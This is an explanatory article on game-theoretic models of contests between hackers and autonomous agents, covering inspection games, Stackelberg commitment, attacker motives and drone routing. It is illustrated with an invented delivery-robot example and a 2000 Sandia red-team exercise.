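# Attacker-defender game models of contests between hackers and autonomous agents

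## What is an attacker-defender game, and where does an autonomous agent fit in?

An attacker-defender game is a mathematical model of a conflict in which one side tries to damage, rob or take over something and the other side tries to protect it. It belongs to game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A modeller lists the players, the moves open to each, what each player knows when they move, and each player's payoff for every combination of moves. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, after costs. Modellers usually assume that both players are rational, meaning only that each chooses whatever gives the highest expected payoff.

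One of the players may be an autonomous agent, a machine or program that senses, decides and acts without a human approving each step. Examples include delivery robots, drones, driverless cars, software that defends a network, and a large language model with access to a bank account. The opponent is a hacker, who may be a person or another program.

Modellers use games rather than accident statistics here because a hacker reacts to the defence. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) compared a driver deciding whether to speed when police might be patrolling with someone deciding whether to stay at home when rain is likely. The driver is in a game, because the police adjust their patrols in response to speeding, while the other person faces a problem for decision theory, because their choice doesn't affect the rain. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating a rational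 opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy".

### A robot, a hacker and four outcomes

A small invented example introduces most of the theory. A delivery robot receives a radio command to open its lid. It can check that the command is genuine, losing 1 in time and battery, or proceed at once with no such loss. A hacker decides whether to attack with a forged command, without knowing what the robot will do. If the hacker attacks and the robot proceeds, the robot loses 10 and the hacker gains 6. If the hacker attacks and the robot checks, the attack always fails and the hacker loses 4.

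| | Hacker attacks | Hacker refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot checks** | robot −1, hacker −4 | robot −1, hacker 0 |
| **Robot proceeds** | robot −10, hacker 6 | robot 0, hacker 0 |

A best response is the move that gives a player the best outcome against a given move by the other. If the hacker attacks, the robot's best response is to check. If the robot checks, the hacker's best response is to refrain, but then the robot does better to proceed. Once the robot proceeds, the hacker does better to attack, so the cycle never ends. Theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) makes the general point that, for any pair of fixed moves, one side would do better to switch.

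The remaining option is to be unpredictable. A player using a mixed strategy chooses moves at random, with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Finding the equilibrium takes two short equations.

Suppose the hacker attacks with probability *q*. Checking gives the robot −1 whether or not the hacker attacks, and proceeding gives it −10*q* on average. If one of these were better, the robot would always choose it, and the two players would again keep switching moves in response to each other. So the two payoffs must be equal, which means 10*q* = 1 and the hacker attacks one time in ten.

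Suppose the robot checks with probability *p*. The hacker's expected payoff is 0 from refraining and 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 6 − 10*p* from attacking. The two are equal when *p* = 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6.

In equilibrium, the robot checks 60 per cent of its commands and the hacker forges 10 per cent of them, so 4 per cent of deliveries end in a successful attack (0.1 × 0.4). The robot's expected payoff is −1 and the hacker's is 0. The robot would do just as well by checking every command.

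An operator can make the Crusoe mistake with the same numbers. Suppose last year's records show that one command in twenty was forged. The operator calculates that the robot loses 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 on average by proceeding without a check and 1 by checking, and so switches the checks off. That would be sound if forgeries, like rain, didn't depend on whether the robot checked. But a rational hacker who learns that the checks are off attacks every time, and the robot's payoff falls to −10.

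### Why a harsher penalty leaves the attack rate alone

The hacker's attack rate of 1/10 is the robot's loss from making a check divided by its loss from a successful attack. The robot's checking rate of 6/(6 + 4) depends only on what the hacker stands to gain and lose. Most people expect the reverse. Each rate depends on the other player's payoffs because a player mixes only when its two moves have the same expected payoff, and the opponent's rate determines when they do. If forgeries rose above one in ten, the robot would do best to check everything, and the hacker would lose by attacking. If they fell below one in ten, the robot would do best to stop checking, and the hacker would gain from every attack.

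In this game, harsher punishment does not reduce the hacker's attack rate. Suppose tougher prosecution raises the hacker's loss from 4 to 9. The attack rate stays at one in ten, but the robot's checking rate drops to 6/(6 + 9) = 0.4, so successful attacks rise from four deliveries in a hundred to six. Tsebelis (1990) reached the same conclusion about criminals and police, arguing that under a wide range of conditions a more severe penalty has no effect on criminal behaviour at equilibrium. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) treats this result as a defect that undermines the case for deterrence, and re-examines it with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread through a population according to how well they do.

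The paradox depends largely on the assumption that neither side learns the other's strategy before choosing its own, and changing that assumption changes the answer.

### What the robot gains by committing first

Suppose the operator publicly commits the robot to checking a random 61 per cent of commands, and the hacker can verify the rate. The hacker's average payoff from attacking is then 6 × 0.39 − 4 × 0.61 = −0.10, so a rational hacker refrains. Each check lowers the robot's payoff by 1, and it has no other losses, so its average payoff is −0.61. The operator can lower the rate to just above 60 per cent, which brings the robot's payoff close to −0.6 instead of −1.

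This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that set their output before their rivals. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) proved a theorem that applies to the robot. It covers two-by-two games with this circular pattern, provided that the defender, when checking at the Nash equilibrium rate, does better if the opponent obeys the rules. The defender's best commitment is then to that same rate, which raises the defender's payoff and leaves the attacker's unchanged. A robot that checks 60 per cent of the time gets −0.6 when the hacker refrains and −4.6 when the hacker attacks. In the Nash equilibrium the hacker attacks one time in ten, so the robot averages −1. If the robot commits to its rate first, the hacker always refrains and the robot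 gets −0.6.

When the robot checks exactly 60 per cent of commands, the hacker is indifferent, and the convention is to break the tie in the defender's favour. In practice the operator sets the rate slightly higher. At 59 per cent an attack is worth +0.10 to the hacker, who then attacks every time, and the robot gets about −4.7. Checking slightly more than necessary lowers the robot's payoff far less. A robot that checks 70 per cent of commands gets −0.7, still better than −1, and deters any hacker whose gain from success is below about 9.3, assuming that the hacker's payoff from failure is still −4.

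Harsher penalties also become useful again when the robot commits. With the hacker's loss at 9, the robot needs to check only a little over 40 per cent of commands, and its payoff improves to about −0.4. The hacker doesn't attack under either penalty, so the harsher one only saves the defender money.

An announcement alone achieves none of this. Once the hacker has given up, every check wastes 1, and an operator who can change course will be tempted to drop the checks quietly. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out that the other side will foresee this and ignore the announcement. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel, or some other device with a verifiable probability, that decides when to inspect. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) sets out the usual argument in security applications, that a defender can build a reputation for a particular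 mixture. A machine may be better placed than a human guard to commit, because its operator can fix the rate in software and let outsiders audit it.

The hacker has to know the rate at which the robot checks commands, but must not know which commands it will check. If the radio traffic revealed them, the hacker would attack only the other 40 per cent, and the robot would get −0.6 − 0.4 × 10 = −4.6. Committing to a mixture is therefore different from drawing a move at random and revealing it. Conitzer works through a small game in which the first player gets 1 without commitment, 2 by committing to a fixed move, and almost 2.5 by committing to a mixture whose outcome stays hidden.

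Under the standard tie-breaking convention, commitment can never leave the defender worse off than a Nash equilibrium, because the defender can always commit to its Nash strategy and do at least as well. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) give this argument in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* and credit it to earlier work by von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir. They also note that a defender who commits must know the attacker's payoffs, while the attacker needs to know only the defender's announced strategy. In the simultaneous game, the hacker must also know the robot's payoffs to settle on one attack in ten, and it is hard to see how a real hacker would learn them.

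The Stackelberg model also has a weakness, because it assumes that attackers watch the defender first, but surveillance costs money and some attackers will not bother with it. Korzhyk and colleagues show that in a large class of security games, where the defender spreads limited guards over several targets, the best strategy to commit to is also a Nash strategy, so the problem is less serious than it might seem. The same is true of the robot, whose best rate is 60 per cent in both versions.

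Commitment gives a player no advantage in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that the most a player can guarantee against the worst possible opponent is also what that player gets in equilibrium. Conitzer shows that Stackelberg and Nash strategies therefore coincide. If the robot's game were zero-sum, the hacker would gain 1 whenever the robot stopped to check and 10 whenever it lost a parcel. No checking rate would deter the hacker, because deterrence depends on there being outcomes that both sides want to avoid. The robot would check everything and get −1, whether or not it announced this in advance.

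### Opponents of unknown type and contests with many rounds

The operator in the example knows that success is worth 6 to the hacker, but a real operator would have to guess. In a Bayesian game, a player has only probabilities for the other player's type, which here means the hacker's combination of motive and skill. The operator might think that nine in ten hackers are thieves with the payoffs above and that the tenth, with a different motive, would gain far more from a ruined delivery. The operator then looks for the checking rate that does best on average over both types. This rate can be hard to compute. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the algorithms of their time for Bayesian security games were practical only for small cases, and that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists do not expect any fast algorithm to solve it in every case.

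The example also ends after one command, whereas a robot makes deliveries all day. A stochastic game covers many steps. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) define it as a game that is in one of a finite number of states at each stage, where the players' moves and the current state together determine the payoffs and the probability of each possible next state. For the robot, the state might record its remaining battery charge and whether someone has already tampered with its software. Shapley introduced the idea in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game.

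Von Stengel's paper solves a game closely related to the stochastic game, in which the defender has only a limited number of inspections. Suppose the robot has battery for two checks and five deliveries still to make, and a failed attack ends the contest with no further penalty. The equilibrium rate of checking for the next command is then 2/5, the number of checks left divided by the number of deliveries left. A penalty for the hacker changes the formula, but as long as the penalty is proportional to the prize, the rate does not depend on how many earlier attacks got through unnoticed. The defender can therefore follow the strategy without knowing what it has missed, which real defenders don't know. Committing to a strategy also deters the attacker here, but only while checks remain. The attacker counts the checks and, once they run out, attacks every remaining delivery until there is nothing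 left to gain.

When a game has very many states, such exact solutions cannot be computed in practice, so researchers use learning algorithms that find good strategies by trial and error.

### From arms control to software agents

Inspection games began with arms control and disarmament in the 1960s and later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). The early problem was how to spread a few inspections over a long period when the inspected state could count the visits. In 1966, Michael Maschler added the idea of an inspector who announces a random schedule and sticks to it. Four decades later, police at Los Angeles International Airport applied the same reasoning with a program called ARMOR, which used a Stackelberg game to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. A sister program, IRIS, assigned US air marshals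 to flights. The players in all these cases were human, even where a computer drew up the schedule.

A machine can take any of three roles in such a game. It is a target when the hacker wants to misdirect, rob or seize the machine itself, as with the delivery robot. It is a guard when it protects something else, such as a network, and decides on its own when to block traffic or shut a computer down. It is an attacker when a program makes the hacker's moves. The equations are the same in each case because a payoff table doesn't record whether a player is a person or a machine. However, players can change roles during a single attack, as an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, showed as early as 2000.

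A group led by Steven Goldsmith built a collective of software agents that ran on several computers at once and shared information about unusual requests. *Sandia-developed intelligent software agents challenge electronic intruders* (Sandia Lab News, 2000) reports that the agents could recognise a slow scan of a computer's entry points, even one spread over a year. They could also close those entry points, tighten firewalls and cut a compromised machine out of the group. In March 2000 they protected five networked computers for two full working days against four members of Sandia's Red Team, professional hackers who test the defences of government and corporate systems. Sandia supplied both sides and wrote the report, and two days is a short trial against intruders whom Goldsmith expected to take "a long time".

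In September Goldsmith invited the Red Team back for a week. Gibbs (2000) watched the rematch and described it in *Red Team versus the Agents*, an article for Scientific American. The agents now guarded a system that sent lists of approved visitors to the guards' desks at sensitive sites. The Red Team had six "flags" to capture, each an outcome the system's owners feared. With the help of an agent programmer who played a corrupt insider, the hackers made a guard's screen display an untrusted name, and the agents did not detect it. By the fifth day the hackers had captured five of the six flags.

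Then a Red Team member who had been reading the system's source code found that the agents would accept messages from outside and execute almost any command in them. *Red Team versus the Agents* reports that the hackers then developed a virus, specific to the agents, that stole cryptographic keys. Goldsmith called this attack the most devastating of the week and said that, if it had come first, it could have given the hackers control of almost any part of the system without an insider. One added line of code closed the hole, and Goldsmith promised the hackers some "evil agents" of their own for the next round.

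The flaw also exposes a limit of the payoff table, because a defender can calculate perfect odds over the moves in the table and still lose to a move that nobody wrote down. Reading the source code put the Red Team in the position of a Stackelberg follower, who sees the defender's strategy before acting. That visibility helped the robot because its strategy was sound, but at Sandia it led the Red Team to the flaw.

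### The complaint about visible moves

Most early game models of hacking assumed that each side could see far more than it can in practice. In *HackAttack*, Ferragut, Brady and colleagues (2016) argued that the overwhelming majority of published cyber games were too simple, often because every player could see every move. Among games with several rounds, they pointed to five studies in which the defender always detects an attack. They objected that such models leave out what is distinctive about hacking: alarms that go off only some of the time, hidden actions, and opponents of unknown ability. They also doubted the payoffs, which they called "very difficult to validate".

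The same objection applies to the delivery robot example, which assumes that checks never fail. Suppose instead that a check catches four forgeries in five. An attack is then worth 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 4 = −2 to the hacker when the robot checks, and the rate of checking needed for deterrence rises from 60 to 75 per cent. If a check catches fewer than three forgeries in five, the hacker gains on average by attacking even a robot that checks every command, so committing to a rate of checking cannot deter attacks.

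In HackAttack, a game built by Ferragut and colleagues, two players compete for ten computers over twenty rounds. A player always notices an attempt to throw them off a machine, but has only a 20 per cent chance of noticing a break-in and a 5 per cent chance of noticing a reconnaissance probe. Both players are attackers, so the game has no defender in the usual sense. Programs choose the moves by looking several steps ahead, as chess programs do. Ferragut and colleagues expected automated play to matter outside the laboratory too, because a human who weighs each decision is likely to be orders of magnitude slower than a well-tuned algorithm.

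In their simulations, a player that knew very little about its opponent often did better to ignore the opponent's possible replies when planning, a result that fits poorly with Tsebelis's warning. Programs that planned this way could still respond to an intrusion once they had detected it, and they used the computation they saved to make longer plans for their own actions.

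## How does the hacker's motive change the payoffs?

The delivery robot's opponent gained 6 from a successful forgery and lost 4 from a failed one. Those payoffs fit a thief who wants the parcel. A hacker who wants to wreck the robot, or just to see whether the trick works, would have different payoffs, and the robot's best checking rate would change with them.

A modeller can turn a motive into a payoff using five quantities: the hacker's direct gain from success (*g*), the time and equipment the attempt takes (*c*), the penalty for failure (*f*), the victim's loss (*D*), and the value the hacker places on each unit of that loss for its own sake (*v*). A successful attack is then worth *g* + *vD* − *c*, and a failed one −*f* − *c*. A thief who values the parcel at 7, puts 1 unit of effort into the attempt and risks a penalty of 3 gets the familiar payoffs of 6 for success and −4 for failure.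 A saboteur has no use for the parcel but values each unit of the robot's loss of 10 at 1.1, so with the same effort a successful attack is worth 11 − 1 = 10. If the saboteur fears no penalty, a failed attack is worth −1.

Liu and Zang (2003), in *Incentive-Based Modeling and Inference of Attacker Intent, Objectives, and Strategies*, built a general framework on this idea. They define an attacker's intent as collecting as much as possible of some incentive, such as money, emotional reward or fame. The attacker's objective also takes account of costs, including the risk of arrest, and of limits that money can't remove, such as a religious scruple or the lack of a secret tool. Liu and Zang suggest either subtracting the cost from the incentive, as in the robot example, or dividing the incentive by the cost. The two methods can rank attacks differently. Subtraction ranks an attack that yields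 10 for a cost of 5 above one that yields 3 for a cost of 1 (5 against 2), but division ranks it below (2 against 3).

### Four hackers and one robot

A hacker who gains *G* from success and loses *L* from failure has no reason to attack once the robot checks a fraction *G*/(*G* + *L*) of its commands. The table applies this threshold to four motives. The robot still loses 1 for each check and 10 for each successful attack.

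| Hacker | Payoff from success | Payoff from failure | Checking rate that deters | Robot's payoff with commitment | Successful attacks per 100 deliveries without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 6 | −4 | 60% | −0.60 | 4 |
| Saboteur | 10 | −1 | 91% | −0.91 | 0.9 |
| Curious hacker | 2 | −8 | 20% | −0.20 | 8 |
| Publicity seeker | 2 | 2 | none | −1 | 0 |

If the robot cannot commit, its payoff is −1 against all four hackers. The thief, the saboteur and the curious hacker each attack one time in ten, because that rate depends only on the robot's payoffs. The publicity seeker attacks every time, so the robot checks every delivery and loses 1 each time. Motive affects the robot's payoff only when the robot can commit, in which case it loses 0.20 per delivery against the curious hacker and 0.91 against the saboteur.

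The last column shows that, without commitment, the curious hacker gets through almost nine times as often as the saboteur, despite having the least to gain and the most to lose. Because this hacker is easily deterred, the robot checks only 20 per cent of commands, so 80 per cent of attacks succeed. The comparison assumes that the robot loses 10 from every successful attack. If it lost 20 from each of the saboteur's, the saboteur would attack only one time in twenty in equilibrium, and the robot's payoff would still be −1.

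Checks do not deter the publicity seeker, who gets the same attention from a failed attack as from a successful one. The robot still checks, but only to limit the damage. This hacker would give up, whatever the checking rate, if the operator changed the radio protocol so that each forgery took more than 2 units of extra effort. Extra effort also deters the thief more than an extra penalty does. One more unit of effort lowers the necessary checking rate from 60 to 50 per cent, while one more unit of penalty lowers it only to about 55, because the thief makes the effort in every attack but incurs the penalty only after a failure.

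Suppose a check catches nine forgeries in ten. Even if the robot checks every command, the saboteur's average payoff is 10 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.1, so the attacks continue. The same check deters the thief if the robot applies it to two-thirds of commands.

### When honest work pays better than crime

The table gives a hacker who refrains a payoff of 0, but someone with the skill to forge commands can usually sell that skill legally. Shim, Allodi and Massacci include this alternative in the payoffs in *Crime Pays If You Are Just an Average Hacker*. Their hacker can write an exploit kit, a package of ready-made attack code, and sell it on a black market, or can sell the same discoveries to software companies or find work testing their defences. Shim and colleagues watched black markets for more than six months and found that criminals usually paid 1,500 to 2,500 US dollars a year for a kit.

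In the main case, legal work pays either 1.0 or 0.3 with equal probability, an average of 0.65. A kit earns 0.8 if nobody disables it. Defenders disable one kit in ten, but only after it has earned nine-tenths of its value (0.72), and its author then loses 0.2. The average return from crime is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (0.72 − 0.2), or about 0.77, which is higher than the average from legal work.

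Shim and colleagues then varied one number at a time, in steps of 0.05 up to 1. Under their formulas, legal work has the higher payoff once the chance of the higher legal income reaches 0.70, the detection rate reaches 0.55, the lower legal income reaches 0.55, or the earnings from a kit fall to 0.65. Raising the penalty or disabling kits sooner is never enough to change the result. For a hacker who values crime at 1.0 and the best legal work at only 0.8, only making crime less profitable helps.

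Penalties fail because the detection rate is low. When defenders catch one kit in ten, the hacker expects to bear only a tenth of any penalty, so the penalty would have to rise from 0.2 to 1.42 before legal work became the better choice. At a detection rate of one in two, a penalty of 0.22 would be enough. A simulation that varies one number at a time can't show this combined effect, and Shim and colleagues acknowledge that interactions between the variables might change their results.

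Their title comes from treating the chance of the higher legal income as a measure of skill. In this reading, very good programmers can expect well-paid legal work, so they stay honest, while average ones turn to crime. But skill in this model raises only the expected legal income. A hacker with an 80 per cent chance of the higher legal income expects 0.86 from honest work, against 0.77 from crime. If the same skill also raised the kit's earnings from 0.8 to 0.9, crime would return about 0.87 and again be the better choice. The inputs are also uncertain, because Shim and colleagues took the odds of good legal pay and the lower legal income from a game model of drug smuggling, and estimated most of the rest from the markets they had watched.

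The idea of an outside option also applies to the robot and is more robust than the particular numbers. Suppose the operator offers a bounty, worth 2 to the hacker, for reporting a flaw instead of exploiting it, and the hacker cannot do both. The thief now refrains at a checking rate of 40 per cent and the saboteur at 73 per cent. The publicity seeker, who gains 2 from any attack, becomes indifferent between attacking and reporting. A slightly larger bounty, or public credit for the discovery, would deter this hacker, which no amount of checking could do. Whether the operator gains overall depends on how many people claim the bounty.

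### A robot that does not know its opponent

Suppose the operator knows only that the next hacker is either the thief or the saboteur, and must commit to one checking rate for both.

Let *s* be the probability that the hacker is a saboteur. At a checking rate of 60 per cent, the thief refrains and the robot gets −0.6, but the saboteur attacks and the robot gets −4.6, so the robot's average payoff is −0.6 − 4*s*. At 91 per cent, neither attacks and the robot gets −0.91. The two rates give the same average payoff when 4*s* = 0.31, or *s* is about 7.7 per cent. An operator who believes that one hacker in ten is a saboteur should therefore choose the higher rate, even though the other nine would stay away at 60 per cent.

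The threshold is low because guarding against a saboteur who isn't there lowers the robot's payoff by only 0.31 per delivery, while failing to guard against one who is there lowers it by 3.69. A checking rate between 60 and 91 per cent is never the best choice. Throughout that range the thief refrains and the saboteur attacks, so extra checks can save parcels but not deter attacks. They save enough parcels to be worthwhile only when *s* is above 10 per cent, and the robot then does better still by raising the rate to 91 per cent.

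If the rare type is the publicity seeker instead, the operator should keep checking 60 per cent until that type's probability reaches 10 per cent, and then check everything. This threshold is higher than the saboteur's because the publicity seeker can't be deterred, so extra checks stop some of its attacks without discouraging any.

Commitment matters here too. If the robot and the hacker choose simultaneously, the robot checks 60 per cent of commands when saboteurs make up less than a tenth of hackers, and 91 per cent when they make up more. Below a tenth, every saboteur attacks, and just enough thieves join them that a tenth of all hackers attack. Above a tenth, no thieves attack and only some saboteurs do. The robot's payoff is −1 in both cases.

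The operator doesn't need an exact value of *s*. Estimates of 20 and 50 per cent lead to the same decision, and errors matter only near 7.7 per cent. In *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues proved a related result for a game in which a defender spreads resources over several targets. If the defender's probabilities for the attacker's types are close enough to the true ones, the defender's equilibrium strategy does not change. How close they must be depends on the players' payoffs. The types in this model are different ways the attacker may misperceive the system, not different motives. In simulations with three types and randomly generated payoffs, small errors left most of the defender's strategies unchanged.

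Other work applies the same framework to larger systems. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) uses it to place decoy computers in a network that faces several attackers. In *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026), a defender commits to a detection strategy with only beliefs about the attacker's profile. A defender can also update its beliefs as alerts arrive, but the robot's operator has only the starting estimate.

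### Stealthy attackers, quick attackers and mixed crowds

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) model attacks on networked household and industrial devices in *A Bayesian game approach for node-based attribution defense against asymmetric information attacks*, and much depends on what their payoff formula leaves out. They distinguish attackers who want to stay hidden for a long time from those who want a fast result and care less about leaving traces. The stealthy type moves stolen data out in small amounts, while the quick type might flood a device with traffic.

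Chen and colleagues' formula starts with the value of the target, scaled by the damage an attack would do. It multiplies this by the probability of success, adds a discounted return from failure, and subtracts the cost of the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the scaled value is 10, the attack costs 1, the defence stops it 60 per cent of the time, and a failed attack still brings a fifth of the full return. The attacker expects (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) × 10 − 1 = 4.2. Even a defence that stops every attack leaves the attacker with 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. Failure carries no penalty, so this attacker behaves like the publicity seeker, and the only deterrent is the cost of the attack. Chen and colleagues also write that attackers benefit only from success, which contradicts the formula.

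In Chen and colleagues' simulations, better detection and a higher defence success rate both reduced attackers' payoffs. But those payoffs hardly changed as attacks became more expensive, which is odd because the formula subtracts that expense. The recommended defence is also questionable. Chen and colleagues solve for the equilibrium mixture, then pick a single fixed defence from it because network managers may prefer one. This would lower the robot's payoff, since it does better by committing to a mixture than to either fixed move.

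Bayesian games usually pit the defender against one opponent of uncertain type, but a system on the internet faces many hackers. *A Game Theoretic Approach for Quantitative Evaluation of Security* (Moayedi and Azgomi, 2009) calls modelling the hacker's behaviour the most serious problem in measuring security quantitatively, and argues that game models need revision to account for the diversity of hackers. Moayedi and Azgomi developed the idea in a 2012 paper, and Schneier (2012) reproduced its abstract in the blog post *Applying Game Theory to Cyberattacks and Defenses*. The 2012 model sorts hackers into classes by motivation and skill. It then describes the system as a Markov chain, which moves between states at fixed rates that depend only on the current state. The hackers' preferences and the distribution of skill in each class determine these rates.

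In an invented example of the method, ten hackers target the robot. Nine are curious beginners who each try once every ten days and succeed one time in ten, for a combined 0.09 break-ins a day. The tenth is a skilled saboteur who tries every five days and succeeds half the time, which adds 0.10. If a repair takes a day on average, the robot spends 0.19/(0.19 + 1), or about 16 per cent, of its time under a hacker's control. If a tenth beginner replaced the saboteur, the figure would be 9 per cent. Motive determines how often each hacker tries, and skill determines how often the attempts succeed, so one hacker in ten can cause more than half of the break-ins.

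A doctoral student in the field who had read the full paper complained under Schneier's post that such frameworks are so hard to compute that their inventors try them only on very simple examples, and that the results don't generalise. This is one reader's comment, but the ten-hacker case has the same weakness, because it treats the rates as fixed. In a game, the saboteur would try less often if the robot checked more.

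### Where the numbers come from

All these models need payoffs, which researchers have mostly assumed. Liu and Zang are unusually explicit about their assumptions. They simulated a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many hijacked computers flood a website with requests. Half of the attacker's payoff was the share of the network link that the flood occupied, and half was the share of legitimate traffic that failed to get through. A flood that fills 80 per cent of the link and shuts out 30 per cent of legitimate traffic would be worth 0.55 to this attacker, but 0.30 to an extortionist who cares only about the victim's lost visitors.

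Liu and Zang played up to 40 attack strategies against ten settings of a defence called pushback, in which a congested router asks the routers upstream to slow suspicious traffic. They found 48 approximate equilibria. In about 99 per cent of these, the attacker used 32 hijacked computers instead of 12, while sending more traffic hardly raised the attacker's payoff. They took these counts as a guide to what attackers would probably do, but a strategy isn't more likely just because it appears in many equilibria. They also assumed the attacker's motive and predicted behaviour from it, and they set the equal weights themselves.

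Expert scoring is another way to get numbers. Tam and Jones, in *Cyber-Risk Assessment for Autonomous Ships*, rated three crewless or nearly crewless ships still at the planning stage. Their framework, MaCRA, scores the reward of each possible attack from 1, for little or no value to the attacker, to 5, for something extremely valuable to almost anyone. A second scale measures how easy the attack is, from 1 for attacks that need a state's resources to 5 for those a novice could carry out with ready-made tools.

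The reward score depends on who is attacking. The *Yara Birkeland*, a Norwegian container ship, would carry fertiliser and chemicals. Tam and Jones thought that terrorists might value this cargo highly for making weapons, while a local competitor might not want it, and that the ship without cargo might be worth nothing to either. In the ship's dealings with its ports, they judged the main dangers to be activists disrupting its service and terrorists stealing from it. Removing the crew also changes the motives. Activists who would not endanger sailors might be willing to damage a ship with no crew aboard, and competitors might risk sabotage, while terrorists would lose the chance to take hostages.

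These scores help an owner decide which systems to protect first, but they are not payoffs. A score of 4 isn't twice as good for the attacker as a score of 2, so we can't meaningfully subtract a penalty from it or use it to calculate a checking rate. Nor do the scales justify adding scores together to compare risks, as Tam and Jones do. The framework also has no separate score for what the attacker loses after a failure, although the gap between the thief's 60 per cent and the curious hacker's 20 per cent depends heavily on that loss.

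### What behaviour reveals about motive

Nobody can observe a hacker's motives directly, so any payoff table for a hacker is arguably guesswork. Liu and Zang concede that attackers with very different intents may take the same action, and that a defender who judges an attacker's rewards by the defender's own values can reach badly misleading conclusions. Experimenters can set the rewards themselves, but outside the laboratory a defender can only infer them from the attacker's behaviour.

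Reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that earns the most of a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this, inferring preferences by looking for rewards that would make observed behaviour sensible. Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to audit logs, a computer's detailed records of its own activity. They traced which programs, files and connections in the logs had influenced one another, then matched parts of the resulting graph to eight kinds of attacker action, such as gaining higher privileges, copying data out or deleting evidence. An algorithm then searched for the weights on six preferences that best explained the sequence of actions. For example, an attacker who keeps deleting evidence gets a high weight on evasion, and one who goes straight for control of the machine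 gets a high weight on impact.

Nobody knew the attackers' true preferences, so Shinde and Doshi ran two different inverse methods and checked whether their results agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the algorithms work, but both methods used the same actions and the same six preferences, so it can't reveal an error in those. None of the six is money, publicity or revenge. Copying data out counts as a sign that the attacker wants to stay in the system for a long time, so a thief who sells records and a spy who reads them would look alike. The methods recover an attacker's style of working, which may help investigators recognise a group that has changed its tools, but they show only indirectly why the group attacks.

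To deter attacks, a defender needs to know only the ratio of the hacker's gain from success to the loss from failure. Doubling the thief's payoffs to 12 and −8 would not change the thief's behaviour, so the operator could not detect the difference from any record of that behaviour. But the robot would still need to check 60 per cent of commands, because the rate depends only on the ratio. The operator could find the ratio by trial. If a hacker who can see the rate attacks when the robot checks 55 per cent of commands and stops when it checks 65 per cent, the ratio is between about 1.2 and 1.9, a range that includes the thief's true ratio of 1.5.

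This test works only if the hacker knows the checking rate, responds rationally, and doesn't attack at a loss to mislead the operator. It also requires some attacks to occur. If a robot already checks 91 per cent of commands, neither thieves nor saboteurs attack, so its records can't show whether either exists. An operator who takes the absence of attacks as evidence that saboteurs are rare, and cuts the rate to 60 per cent, repeats the Crusoe mistake.

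Sometimes a defender can respond to a hacker's immediate goal without knowing the motive behind it. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) describes a proposal to infer where an attacker is trying to steer an autonomous vehicle, then treat that place as a danger zone by penalizing the states the attacker seems to value most. The vehicle's controller can do this without knowing whether the hacker wants to steal the vehicle or crash it, although the operator would need to know that to set a deterrent.

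## How are attacks on drones and driverless vehicles modelled, and who wins?

The delivery robot's hacker only had to decide whether to attack, but someone attacking a moving vehicle must also choose where to wait, and the operator must choose a route. Modellers call this a network interdiction game, in which one side travels through a network and the other chooses where to stop it. In simulations, attackers do very well against vehicles that always take the fastest route. Operators can avoid much of this loss by varying the route, but only if they choose the probability of each route well and the map has enough alternatives.

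### Danger points and lost drones

*A Game of Drones* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2019) models a drone that carries goods or medicine from a warehouse to a customer. An attacker might fire a rifle at the drone or send it a false GPS signal, but can reach it only from certain places, such as hills and tall buildings with a clear line of sight. The drone has infinitely many possible paths, so the model reduces the map to these places, called danger points, and the quickest flights between them. Each danger point has a probability *p* that an attack from there succeeds.

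After a successful attack, the operator sends another drone from the warehouse and the attacker can try again. The replacement delay includes the time the operator needs to notice the loss and prepare a new drone. The operator wants to minimize the expected delivery time and the attacker wants to maximize it, so the game is zero-sum. It is also a Stackelberg game in which the attacker, as leader, commits to a danger point and the drone responds with a path.

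Suppose the drone's path crosses the point where the attacker is waiting. Each drone gets past with probability 1 − *p*, so the operator loses *p*/(1 − *p*) drones on average before one gets through. Each loss wastes the flight time to that point and the replacement delay. This gives the formula:

expected delivery time = path time + *p*/(1 − *p*) × (time to that point + replacement delay)

The average number of drones the operator loses rises steeply with *p*, from one when *p* is 0.5 to three when it is 0.75 and nine when it is 0.9.

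An invented example has two paths and a replacement delay of 10 minutes. The short path takes 20 minutes and has a danger point at minute 10, where *p* is 0.5. The long path takes 30 minutes and has a danger point at minute 15, where *p* is 0.25. If the attacker and the drone both choose the short path, the expected time is 20 + 1 × (10 + 10) = 40 minutes. If both choose the long path, it is 30 + ⅓ × (15 + 10), or about 38.3 minutes.

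| | Attacker on the short path | Attacker on the long path |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone takes the short path** | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| **Drone takes the long path** | 30 minutes | 38.3 minutes |

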